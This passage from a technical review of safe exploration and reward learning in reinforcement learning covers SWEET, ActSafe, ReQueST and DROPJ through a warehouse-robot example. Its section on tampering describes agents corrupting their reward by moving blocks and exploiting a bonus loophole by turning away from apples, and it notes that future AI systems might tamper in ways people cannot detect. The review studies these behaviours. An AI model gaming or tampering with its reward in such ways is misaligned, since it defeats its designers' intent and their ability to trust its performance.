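The collision cost is one such function $u$, so a policy's true expected cost is at most its estimated cost plus $U$. SWEET uses this sum to decide which policies the robot may run:

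$$
\text{safe set} =
\begin{cases}
\{\pi_0\} & \text{if } \hat V_c^{\pi_0} + U(\pi_0) \ge d - \kappa/2,\\[2pt]
\{\pi : \hat V_c^{\pi} + U(\pi) \le d\} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

For the warehouse robot, $d = 0.10$ and $\kappa = 0.06$, so the threshold in the first line is 0.07. The robot runs only its baseline policy until that policy's estimated cost plus $U$ falls below 0.07. If the estimate is close to the true value of 0.04, this happens when $U$ drops below about 0.03.

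From then on, the robot always runs the policy in the safe set with the largest $U$, because the estimated dynamics may be most wrong for that policy. The new data lower $U$, so more policies pass the check. The robot stops exploring when the largest $U$ in the safe set is below a threshold $T$. Once it is given a reward function, it plans with the estimated dynamics and again adds $U$ to the estimated cost.

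The short cut has an expected cost of 0.20, so it cannot pass the check as long as the bounds hold. But a policy that takes the short cut in one delivery out of ten and otherwise follows the baseline has an expected cost of 0.056, which leaves about 0.044 for $U$. SWEET can therefore learn about dangerous behaviour by trying it occasionally. An expected-cost budget allows this, but anyone standing in the busy aisle during that one delivery faces the full risk of the short cut.

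Huang and colleagues also give a version for problems with too many states to count, provided that a limited number of features describe the dynamics. The agent has to learn these features. In this version, the robot takes a random action with probability $\kappa/6$, here 0.01, at each of two steps. SWEET sets aside 0.02 of the budget for these random actions, so a new policy passes only if its estimated cost plus $U$ is at most 0.08.

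### From small doses to every policy

When exploration stops, $U$ is small for every policy in the safe set. But the best policy for a later reward may lie outside that set, and a later constraint may allow quite different policies. Huang and colleagues therefore prove that if $U$ is small for every policy in the safe set, it is also small for every policy outside it.

Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy with the largest $U$ of all, and suppose that it fails the check. Now consider a mixture $\pi_\gamma$ that follows $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. Its estimated cost changes in proportion to $\gamma$. The proof also requires $U$ to be *concave*, which means that a mixture has at least its proportional share of the uncertainty:

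$$U(\pi_\gamma) \ge \gamma\,U(\tilde\pi) + (1-\gamma)\,U(\pi_0).$$

The baseline's estimated cost plus $U$ is at most 0.07 by this time, so 0.03 of the budget is left. Estimated cost and $U$ both lie between 0 and 1, so going all the way from the baseline to $\tilde\pi$ raises their sum by at most 2. If both rose in proportion, the robot could therefore go at least $0.03/2 = 0.015$ of the way. If $U$ rises faster at first, the robot has to stop earlier, but by then $U$ has already reached the same share. Either way, some mixture in the safe set has a $U$ of at least $0.015\,U(\tilde\pi)$. Since every policy in the safe set has a $U$ of at most $T$,

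$$U(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{T}{0.015} \approx 67\,T .$$

Without concavity, a policy that mixes in a little of an unfamiliar policy could look well understood even though the unfamiliar policy itself was not. The usual way of capping uncertainty estimates breaks concavity, so Huang and colleagues cap each state's value after averaging over actions, instead of capping each action's value separately.

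Repeating the argument with the lowest-cost policy in place of the baseline gives a tighter limit $\bar U$ on the uncertainty of all policies. Suppose people later supply a reward and a new constraint, under which the safest possible policy has a safety margin of $\Delta'$. The best permitted policy may narrowly fail the check, because its estimated cost plus $U$ can exceed the new budget by $2\bar U$. Mixing in a little of the safest policy brings the total back within the budget and lowers the return by at most $3\bar U/\Delta'$. Errors in the estimated reward add at most $2\bar U$ to this loss. The total loss is then at most $5\bar U/\Delta'$, so $\bar U \le \epsilon\Delta'/5$ keeps it within $\epsilon$.

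The new constraint protects people only when the robot runs the final policy. If the builders learn after exploration that the robot must not stop in front of a fire exit, they can plan a policy that avoids this. But the robot may already have blocked the exit many times while exploring, because SWEET checked only the costs it was given.

### How much more data safety takes

The title of the paper by Huang and colleagues describes the additional amount of data as nearly none. Their theorem for a finite number of states limits the number of exploration episodes to about

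$$HSA\left(S+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\Delta^2\,\bar U^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $\Delta$ is the safety margin of the safest possible policy during exploration, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such margin across all constraints that people might impose. The theorem sets $\bar U$ to the smallest of $\kappa/16$, $d/4$, $\epsilon/2$, $\Delta_{\min}/2$ and $\epsilon\Delta_{\min}/5$.

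In the warehouse, suppose that standing still has zero cost, so that $\Delta = 0.10$, and that later constraints are equally tight, so that $\Delta_{\min} = 0.10$. With a target error of 0.1, the smallest of the five terms, and therefore $\bar U$, is $\epsilon\Delta_{\min}/5 = 0.002$, which makes the factor $1/(\Delta^2\bar U^2)$ 25 million. Without constraints, all the margins are 1, $\bar U$ is 0.02 and the factor is 2,500, so the constraints make the leading term 10,000 times larger.

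Huang and colleagues are right that the bound grows with the number of states and actions and with the accuracy just as it does without constraints. But this comparison treats the margins as constants, and the constant factors that depend on them are very large when the budget is tight. A more cautious baseline policy would not help here, because $\kappa$ affects the leading term only when it is below 0.032. In the version with learned features, the leading term also includes $1/\kappa^2$, which multiplies it by about another 280.

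These figures compare upper bounds, and the robot might need far less data in practice. But if the real requirement grew as the bound does, the robot would need 10,000 times as many episodes as an unconstrained robot. If it used its whole budget of 0.10 in each episode, it would cause 1,000 times as many collisions as an unconstrained robot that collided in every episode.

The first phase alone could be long. In the simplest case, the baseline policy passes through the same 20 states and actions in every delivery. If the constant in SWEET's bonus is 1, $U(\pi_0)$ is then at least $80/\sqrt n$ after $n$ deliveries, and it takes more than seven million deliveries to bring it below 0.03. But about 2,000 deliveries are enough to estimate the baseline's collision probability directly to within 0.03 with 95% confidence. SWEET needs so many more because $U$ has to hold for every possible cost and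 reward, and because its constants come from a proof. A practical version would need a sharper estimate of the error.

### Growing a safe set

Counting visits works only if the robot repeatedly returns to exactly the same state. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never does. Methods for continuous systems rely instead on smoothness, which means that what the robot learns in one place also gives some information about nearby places and similar policies. These methods start from a small safe set and enlarge it step by step.

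Much of this work follows SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt chooses an input, such as the settings of a controller, and measures the result. It predicts the results of untried inputs with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for each input. The uncertainty is smaller near earlier measurements. SafeOpt tries an input only if even the pessimistic end of the prediction is safe. If a robot is known to be safe at 0.5 metres per second, SafeOpt might establish that 0.6 is safe, take measurements there, and move on to 0.7.

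Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that SafeOpt can try any approved input next, whatever it tried before. A robot collecting data at the far end of an aisle, however, has to drive there and back, so it needs a safe route both ways as well as a safe destination. Turchetta and colleagues added these route requirements in 2016, but for known dynamics.

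Seeking reward doesn't by itself enlarge the safe set. Suppose the best delivery policy lies outside the set, and all the policies near the edge earn slightly less than the one the robot is using. A robot that follows the reward will never visit the edge, so it will never learn that the better policy is safe. An explorer without a reward avoids this problem because it is guided only by uncertainty.

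### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, extended this approach to policies with many parameters, such as neural networks, by learning the dynamics rather than the safety of each policy separately. Their method models the next state as

$$s_{h+1} = f(s_h,a_h) + w_h ,$$

where $f$ is unknown and $w_h$ is random noise. A Gaussian process gives a prediction for $f$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$. All the functions that fit the data within this uncertainty form the set $\mathcal M$ of plausible dynamics.

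ActSafe has two phases. During the first, the robot ignores the reward and runs the policy in the safe set whose trajectory promises the most uncertainty:

$$\max_{\pi \in \text{safe set}}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb E_{f,\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\|\sigma(s_h,a_h)\right\|\right].$$

After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising the reward, still within the safe set. The builders can therefore run the exploration phase before they have a reward function.

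ActSafe builds its safe set pessimistically, calculating the expected cost of each policy already in the set under the worst plausible dynamics. It can add a new policy if this worst-case cost, plus a term for how much the two policies' actions differ, stays within the budget. If the budget is 0.10 and the robot's baseline has a worst-case cost of 0.06, ActSafe can add policies whose difference term is at most 0.04. As the robot learns, the baseline's worst-case cost falls towards its true value of 0.04, so ActSafe can add policies that differ more from the baseline.

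The proof of safety assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe policy and that the noise is Gaussian. It also assumes that the dynamics belong to a family of smooth functions that the chosen Gaussian process can represent, with a known limit on their complexity. The cost function must be known and change smoothly. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision does not meet this condition, so the builders would have to replace it with one that rises as the robot gets dangerously close to someone.

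Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget. They also prove that, after enough exploration, the robot can find a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by safely expanding its starting set. The number of exploration episodes the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

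The restriction to reachable policies can rule out better ones. Suppose the robot's baseline passes a pillar on the left and a faster route passes it on the right. Changing gradually from one policy to the other would at some point steer the robot straight at the pillar, so gradual expansion never reaches the right-hand route. SWEET's theorem avoids this problem because SWEET moves between policies by changing how often the robot uses each one. A robot that goes left 99 times and right once never drives at the pillar, but if the right-hand route is dangerous, the robot discovers this by taking it.

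The first tests of ActSafe, by As and colleagues, used two classic simulated tasks, in which the agent has to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a moving cart. The agent explored for ten episodes and then planned for the swing-up reward. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version that differed only in trusting the average prediction instead of the worst case did incur costs, which supports the case for pessimism. A method that explored without regard to safety also incurred costs. Both alternatives ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

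For tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks trained on the same data, and used the differences between their predictions to measure uncertainty. Networks that start with random weights can't predict what is dangerous, so As and colleagues first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement. After this warm-up, which made up less than 5% of all the data, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with on navigation tasks from Safety Gym. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a dynamics model. On harder versions, where the agent received a reward only on reaching the goal, starting by exploring where the model was uncertain worked much better than pursuing the reward from the start.

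The warm-up limits what can be concluded from these visual results about a robot working among people. As and colleagues compare it to collecting data in a controlled setting, such as a fenced-off hall. If the builders have no such place, the robot has to take the 200,000 warm-up steps in the aisles. The theorem also does not cover this version, because a handful of networks can all be wrong in the same way.

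### Checking a finite number of possible worlds

The worst plausible dynamics are usually too hard to compute, so ActSafe and similar methods approximate them in practice and lose the safety guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a finite number of plausible dynamics at random and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly lowered budget under each of them. An accepted policy is safe under the true dynamics if at least one sample is close enough to them. As data come in, the algorithm trims each sample to fit them, and the check becomes less strict. The cost function must be known but need not be smooth, so it can be a plain collision cost.

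The proof requires one sample to be very close to the true dynamics. For a robot with four state variables and 20 steps per episode, and a starting policy whose safety margin is 0.06 under all initially plausible dynamics, that sample must match the true dynamics everywhere to within 0.000075 standard deviations of the noise. A random draw is very unlikely to come that close, so the required number of samples is huge. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in their experiments.

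To make the robot explore, Wendl and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward, whose size needs careful tuning. Vignola and colleagues instead let the robot pursue the task reward but require each policy to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty. Exploration ends when no policy that passes the safety check meets this requirement. By then, the learned dynamics are accurate for all the policies that pass. This stopping rule doesn't depend on the reward, so the resulting model should also suit a reward supplied later, but Vignola and colleagues prove their result only for a reward given at the start. Their theorem, like ActSafe's, covers only policies that the robot can reach from its starting set through a continuous series of safe ones.

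In simulation, the method swung up the pendulum and the pole without violating the constraint and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres to a goal. They replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and used recorded drives as a starting point. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout, while a version that used only the average estimate incurred higher costs. The experiment used real hardware at high speed, but with a single obstacle, which did not move.

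All these methods assume that someone puts the robot back at the start after each episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) needs no resets and requires safety in every state rather than on average. As *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out, a robot without resets cannot avoid an accident by ending the episode just before it happens. It therefore needs a policy that stays safe indefinitely.

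### Learning to explore somewhere else first

The builders may have a simulator or a test hall where collisions do no harm. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses such a setting to train an explorer called the safe guide, or SaGui. Without any task reward, the guide learns to keep its safety costs within the budget, vary its actions and cover as much ground as possible at each step. It may violate the constraint any number of times during this training.

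Once the real task and its reward are known, a second policy, the student, starts learning in the real environment. The student acts in each episode until the first cost occurs, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student also earns a bonus for acting as the guide would, and the bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the training environment is also safe in the real one if both have the same actions, the real budget is at least as large, and the same behaviour leads to the same expected costs in both. The last condition is hard to check for a warehouse that the builders don't yet understand. In three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with ten training runs each, SaGui and a competitor that had an expert already trained on the real task were the only methods that behaved safely throughout. Continuing to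 train a pre-trained safe policy did not prevent violations. Without the bonus for covering ground, the guide was still safe but explored a smaller area, and its students took longer to learn the task.

The handover works in Safety Gym because costs there build up step by step while the agent is in a dangerous area, so the guide can still prevent most of them. The warehouse robot's first cost is the collision itself, so the episode already has its full cost of 1 when the guide takes over. The builders would need an earlier signal for the handover, such as a person within one metre of the moving robot.

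A guide can also do all the exploring without a student. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy in a simulator to travel along the edge of the region where the simulator is reliable, then keep it fixed while it collects data in the real world, so engineers can test the exact policy beforehand. Rewarding the policy only for being at the edge fails because the robot drives there and stops. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore add a reward for moving along the edge, in a direction where the uncertainty stays the same. Their method needs a reliable estimate of how wrong the simulator is in each state, and they tested it only on a two-dimensional navigation task where they specified this estimate by hand.

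### When the cost function is unknown too

SWEET, ActSafe, and Vignola and colleagues all assume that the cost function is known. Their pessimistic checks cannot be used unless someone has specified what counts as harmful.

Murali and colleagues' algorithm learns an unknown safety value and an unknown reward from noisy measurements, but it requires exact knowledge of where each action leads. Its main advantage is speed. The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a robot with a small onboard computer. The algorithm instead uses a weighted average of nearby measurements, so each new measurement changes only the estimates for neighbouring places and takes the same time to process however many came before. On a map of Martian terrain, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing and caused no violations, while an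 earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and caused one.

They also report that their method found 1,979 safe states, while the earlier one found 674. The map has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells, and it is unclear how much more of the map their method made available to explore. Averaging over neighbours also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only that the final policy's reward per step is within a little over 0.16 of the best achievable.

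Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting closer to the builders' situation, in which both the dynamics and the cost function are unknown. The robot gets a noisy measurement of the cost at each step. It also measures several rewards, such as speed and energy use, but nobody has yet decided how to weigh them. The robot explores where it is uncertain about the dynamics and the rewards, and runs a policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the budget. Afterwards, it can compute a nearly optimal policy for any weighting without further data.

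If the robot knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's expected cost, then with high probability no policy it runs exceeds the budget. Li and colleagues show that the robot can also estimate the expected cost itself and still avoid every violation. If it has to find the safe policy too, it will violate the budget at first, but the total violation stays below a fixed limit, however long it explores.

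These guarantees hold for a finite number of states and require a sensor that reports the cost. A bumper, for example, can detect that the robot has hit someone, but not that someone had to jump out of its way.

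## Learning the reward from judgements of imagined behaviour

Exploration gives the builders of the warehouse robot data about the dynamics, but they still have no reward function and may not have listed every danger. A person watching a video of a delivery can spot dangers that no sensor detects. A dynamics model can generate the video, so the person can mark the behaviour as unsafe before any robot has behaved that way.

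Reddy and colleagues built their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), on this idea. Each query is a short clip of imagined behaviour that a person labels.

### From recordings to a reward model

ReQueST starts by fitting a dynamics model to recorded trajectories. Together with a model of the starting states, this gives every imaginable trajectory $\tau$ a probability:

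$$\hat P(\tau) \propto \hat P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \hat P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

If the states are camera images, one neural network compresses each image into a few dozen numbers, and the dynamics model predicts only those numbers. Another network turns the predictions back into images a person can watch.

The algorithm then generates a clip, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks, four in the experiments, learn to predict the labels. If $p_{\text{good}}$, $p_{\text{neutral}}$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ are their average probabilities for the three labels, the predicted reward of a step is

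$$\hat R = p_{\text{good}}\,R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{neutral}}\,R_{\text{neutral}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}\,R_{\text{unsafe}} .$$

After each round of labels, the algorithm retrains the networks and generates new clips, until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent does not act in the real environment until then. It uses the dynamics model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores each sequence with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one and plans again.

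The designers choose the three values of $R$ by hand, and these determine how much danger the agent accepts. In a navigation test, Reddy and colleagues set good to 1, neutral to 0 and unsafe to $-10$. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then scores $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, which is worse than a neutral step. In a car-racing game they set good to 10 and unsafe to $-1$, to keep the car from becoming too cautious, so a step with even odds of good and unsafe scores 4.5. ReQueST can learn which states are unsafe, but it treats danger as a fixed penalty and has no way to keep the expected cost within a budget such as the warehouse robot's 0.10.

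### Choosing what to show

Most clips of a warehouse robot chosen at random would show it crossing an empty aisle, and labelling them would waste people's time. The ideal clip is the one whose label would most improve the final policy. Finding it would mean working out the best policy for every possible answer, in an environment that the agent has not yet seen. ReQueST instead searches for the clip

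$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log \hat P(\tau),$$

where $J$ is a rough measure of how useful a label would be and the other term rewards realism. If clip A is 100 times less likely than clip B under the dynamics model, the search prefers A only if its $J$ is higher by more than $\lambda \log 100 \approx 4.6\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ realism no longer counts, and a clip could show the robot passing through a shelf. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as $\lambda = \infty$, the search chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model determines everything that follows.

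In every round, ReQueST generates one clip for each of four versions of $J$. Leike and Reddy describe these clips in the car-racing game once the reward model was fully trained.

| What the search looks for | Clip in the car-racing game | Fault that a label can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement between the reward networks | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | The networks do not yet agree where danger begins |
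| Highest predicted reward | The car follows the road round a bend | The reward model gives high scores to bad behaviour |
| Lowest predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as possible | The labels include too few unsafe states, or the model puts the danger in the wrong place |
| Greatest distance from clips already labelled | The car stands still | The networks agree about behaviour that nobody has labelled |

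Disagreement between networks does not measure the uncertainty of each network's own prediction. Suppose the robot passes half a metre from a person. If two networks give this a 100% chance of being safe and two give it 0%, the disagreement is high, and a label will correct two of them. If all four give it a 50% chance, the measured disagreement is zero. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people can stop labelling once they too find the most uncertain clips hard to judge.

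The clips with the highest predicted reward are meant to expose *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted. In the navigation test, the reward model began with a few demonstrations of an agent moving up and to the right until it reached a goal. It wrongly predicted a higher reward for continuing past the goal in the same direction. The search soon produced clips of the agent in the far corner, and labelling these clips as neutral corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

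How much each kind of clip helped depended on the task. Leaving out the lowest-reward clips hurt most in the car-racing game, where few other clips showed the car off the road. In the navigation test, only leaving out the most uncertain clips hurt. In a test on handwritten digits, the most novel clips helped at first but later became repetitive and used up labels.

### Tests with simulated users

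Reddy and colleagues did not use human labellers. A program that knew the true reward function supplied the labels.

In the navigation test, a point moves across a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent starts at the lower left during training and at the upper right, beside the trap, in the final test. ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states in a separate set of trajectories, and its agent never entered the trap. The two baselines used labels only for what the agent did in the training environment, where it acted at random in one baseline and pursued the current learned reward in the other. Both baselines detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs.

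This result shows the value of choosing clips freely, but it provides little evidence about unknown dynamics. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics of the navigation task by hand and set $\lambda$ to 0. Each clip was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so the search could place the agent directly in the trap. They also chose the training and testing starting points to make the training environment misleading. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

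The car-racing game was a harder test because the dynamics model had to learn from images. Clips that did not have to follow the dynamics model were incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a recorded image and used the model to generate the rest. In the results Leike and Reddy show, the resulting agent's score peaked near 1,700, while both baselines stayed below 1,000.

ReQueST visits no unsafe states while it learns the reward, but it can visit them earlier, when it collects data for the dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues collected this data with random policies, which they acknowledge may enter unsafe states. They argue that one dynamics model can serve many tasks, so the harm need not be repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random data. A car that leaves the road in a game hurts nobody, but the builders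 of the warehouse robot would have to use one of these alternatives or explore within the budget, and most methods for exploring that way require a known cost function.

### A three-dimensional test with real people

Rahtz and colleagues had people explore the environment and provide the labels, instead of using random exploration and simulated labels. Their agent has a first-person view of a simulated arena and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

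Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each. They were told to visit every part and look at everything from many angles without falling off, and eating apples was secondary. They produced 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds each. If the warehouse robot recorded 15,000 deliveries with its baseline policy, it would be expected to collide 600 times.

Contractors taught the reward model by drawing *reward sketches*. As a clip plays, the person draws a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing in each frame. The instructions called for zero when no apple was in view and a rising curve as the agent approached one. The curve had to drop to the minimum as soon as the agent came near the edge, even if an apple was within reach. One contractor sketched 500 clips of random behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues then used the resulting reward model to find another 200 clips to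 sketch, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest. They put the work at 10 person-hours, although 700 sketches at their figure of 90 seconds each would take 17.5 hours.

Sketches worked much better than labelling clips as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent trained on labels could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so there were hardly any "good" labels. Sketches also reward the agent for getting closer to an apple.

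The trained agent ate 2 of the 3 apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate 1 and fell off in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, given the true reward, learned to eat all 3, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before learning not to. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena.

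Learning did not require these mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The deployed agent was about as safe as before, even though its dynamics model had not been trained on any falls. The contractors had marked the area near the edge as bad, which was enough to keep the agent away.

The agent was also very slow. Before every 50 actions, it imagined 128 possible futures of 100 steps each. With 50 computers working in parallel, an episode took about 15 minutes, compared with about 15 seconds for a person at the keyboard. Rahtz and colleagues could pause their simulated arena while the agent planned, but a robot working among people cannot pause its surroundings.

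### Tampering with the reward and gaming it

Another version of the arena tests whether an agent will interfere with its own reward. Two red blocks stand on the floor, and the distance between them determines an ordinary agent's reward. Pushing one block corrupts the reward only until the next step, when the environment moves the block back, but pushing the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

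The ordinary algorithm learned to push the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward permanently high, and it barely ate any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were close to the apples. Its reward came from the sketches, so moving the blocks did not increase it, and the contractors had also marked closeness to a block as bad. The experiment shows that learning the reward from people can remove one opportunity for tampering, but not what an agent would do if it could alter the sketches or the reward model.

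The ReQueST agent did find a loophole in a hand-written bonus. The sketches reward being close to an apple, so the best policy would be to stand next to one and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 points, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. They expected this pattern when the agent ate an apple and it vanished from view. But the agent could also produce it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and could then turn back and collect the bonus again. The search for high-reward clips used the reward model without the bonus, so it was not designed to find this trick.

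A reward model with memory of earlier frames might have made the bonus unnecessary. Rahtz and colleagues' model evaluated one frame at a time, and a single frame can't show that an apple was there a moment ago. The warehouse builders would have the same problem, because a single frame can't show that the robot has just put down a crate.

### What people cannot see or judge

Blurred predictions made both the labels and the planning worse. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Training on more data helped, but even a model trained on 100,000 trajectories had these faults. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the model's design was the main limit.

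Contractors were instructed to sketch zero when a clip was too blurred to follow, the same value as for a harmless moment with no apple in sight. If a dynamics model turned a person in the aisle into a smudge, the warehouse robot would learn from such labels that the smudge was harmless. Letting contractors skip blurred frames would avoid the false label, but the reward model would learn nothing about those frames.

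Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to rely on people to recognise danger in today's tasks, but warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar concern about decisions with long-term consequences, such as running a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a person may be unable to judge a clip.

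ReQueST also depends to some extent on the existence of nearly unsafe states. Contractors can mark the area beside a cliff as one for the agent to avoid. But a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe as soon as it lets go. The dynamics model might learn what happens next from recordings of dropped plastic cups, but only if it generalises to porcelain. Some tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, also need rare experts to collect the data, and it is hard to predict how much data a real household task would need.

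Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings of their reward models by running agents in the actual arena, an option that a real project would not have.

### Better questions in less time

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tried ReQueST on the car-racing game with a real person giving the labels. Generating each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The best reward model needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting and more than an hour and a half labelling.

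Their own method, DROPJ, lets a person drive the car inside the learned simulator. All the clips came from five minutes of driving, some of it deliberately onto the grass. They were more varied than ReQueST's and, with the same kind of labels, led to better driving at every number of labels tested, although the difference between the best models was only weakly significant ($p = 0.06$). People may be good at imagining useful situations, but they can include only the dangers they think of, whereas ReQueST's search for high-reward clips can find loopholes nobody thought of. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the two approaches can be combined.

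DROPJ also replaces labels for single steps with comparisons between clips. A standard model of such comparisons gives the probability that a person prefers clip $\tau_1$ to clip $\tau_2$ as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\hat R(\tau_2)-\hat R(\tau_1)\right)},$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total predicted reward of a clip. DROPJ first asks whether each clip is safe, and asks for a preference only if both are. Training then adjusts the rewards to bring $P$ close to a target. The target is 1 if only $\tau_1$ is safe, but 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers $\tau_1$. A target of 0.75 calls for a reward difference of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. No finite difference reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

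After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car slowed down for bends and almost never touched the grass. It touched the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences, but it also covered less road than the best of them. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. The proof shows that safety answers influence training more strongly, but it gives no upper bound on how often the car will leave the road. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so a clip of a scuffed crate and a clip of a broken leg would count as equally bad.

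The builders can separate such cases by giving each kind of danger its own target. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried this in a version of the game with potholes and other cars. When they lowered the target for collisions with other cars, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. Another option is to learn the dangers as separate constraints rather than as parts of one reward.

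The method tolerated mistakes about quality much better than mistakes about danger. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. When more than about 15% of the answers about pairs that included an unsafe clip were wrong, its safety fell sharply. People seem to agree more about danger than about quality. A second person was given the same 600 questions, and among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. However, both skipped 172 of the 600 questions, often because the simulator had produced something unreal or ambiguous, so the agreement figures leave out many of the hardest cases.

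More answers cannot make up for a poor dynamics model. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn the dynamics from a fixed set of recordings and the reward from comparisons. For comparisons between recorded trajectories, they prove that with high probability the final policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most about

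$$\frac{C_{\text{dyn}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{steps}}}} + \frac{C_{\text{rew}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{comp}}}},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $N_{\text{steps}}$ is the number of recorded steps and $N_{\text{comp}}$ the number of comparisons. $C_{\text{dyn}}$ is large if the recordings rarely cover what the best policy would do. If the term for the dynamics is 0.2, even a million comparisons cannot bring the bound below 0.2.

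Pace and colleagues then developed a method that asks people about simulated trajectories instead. It chooses clips from policies that could still be the best, because the exact reward of behaviour that the agent will never choose doesn't matter. This reduces the number of questions but may leave out clips of dangerous behaviour. In Reddy and colleagues' car-racing test, the clips of the worst driving contributed most. Pace and colleagues also add a safeguard that ReQueST lacks. Their final policy maximises the predicted reward minus penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics, which discourages the agent from going where its simulator is unreliable.

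### What video world models change

Rahtz and colleagues trained each dynamics model from scratch, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors. Researchers now often adapt a large video generator to a robot, after the generator has already learned from general video how objects look and move. The adapted model, which predicts future video from the robot's actions, is usually called a *video world model*. *SafeDojo* (2026) adapted a public video generator to groups of four robot-arm tasks with 1,500 trajectories per group, a tenth of the number Rahtz and colleagues collected.

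Generated video is now good enough for people to judge robots by it. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. People watched eight-second imagined episodes and marked each as a success or failure. The researchers compared these judgements with the results of more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The ranking of eight policies based on the imagined episodes was accurate, and predicted success rates correlated strongly with real ones.

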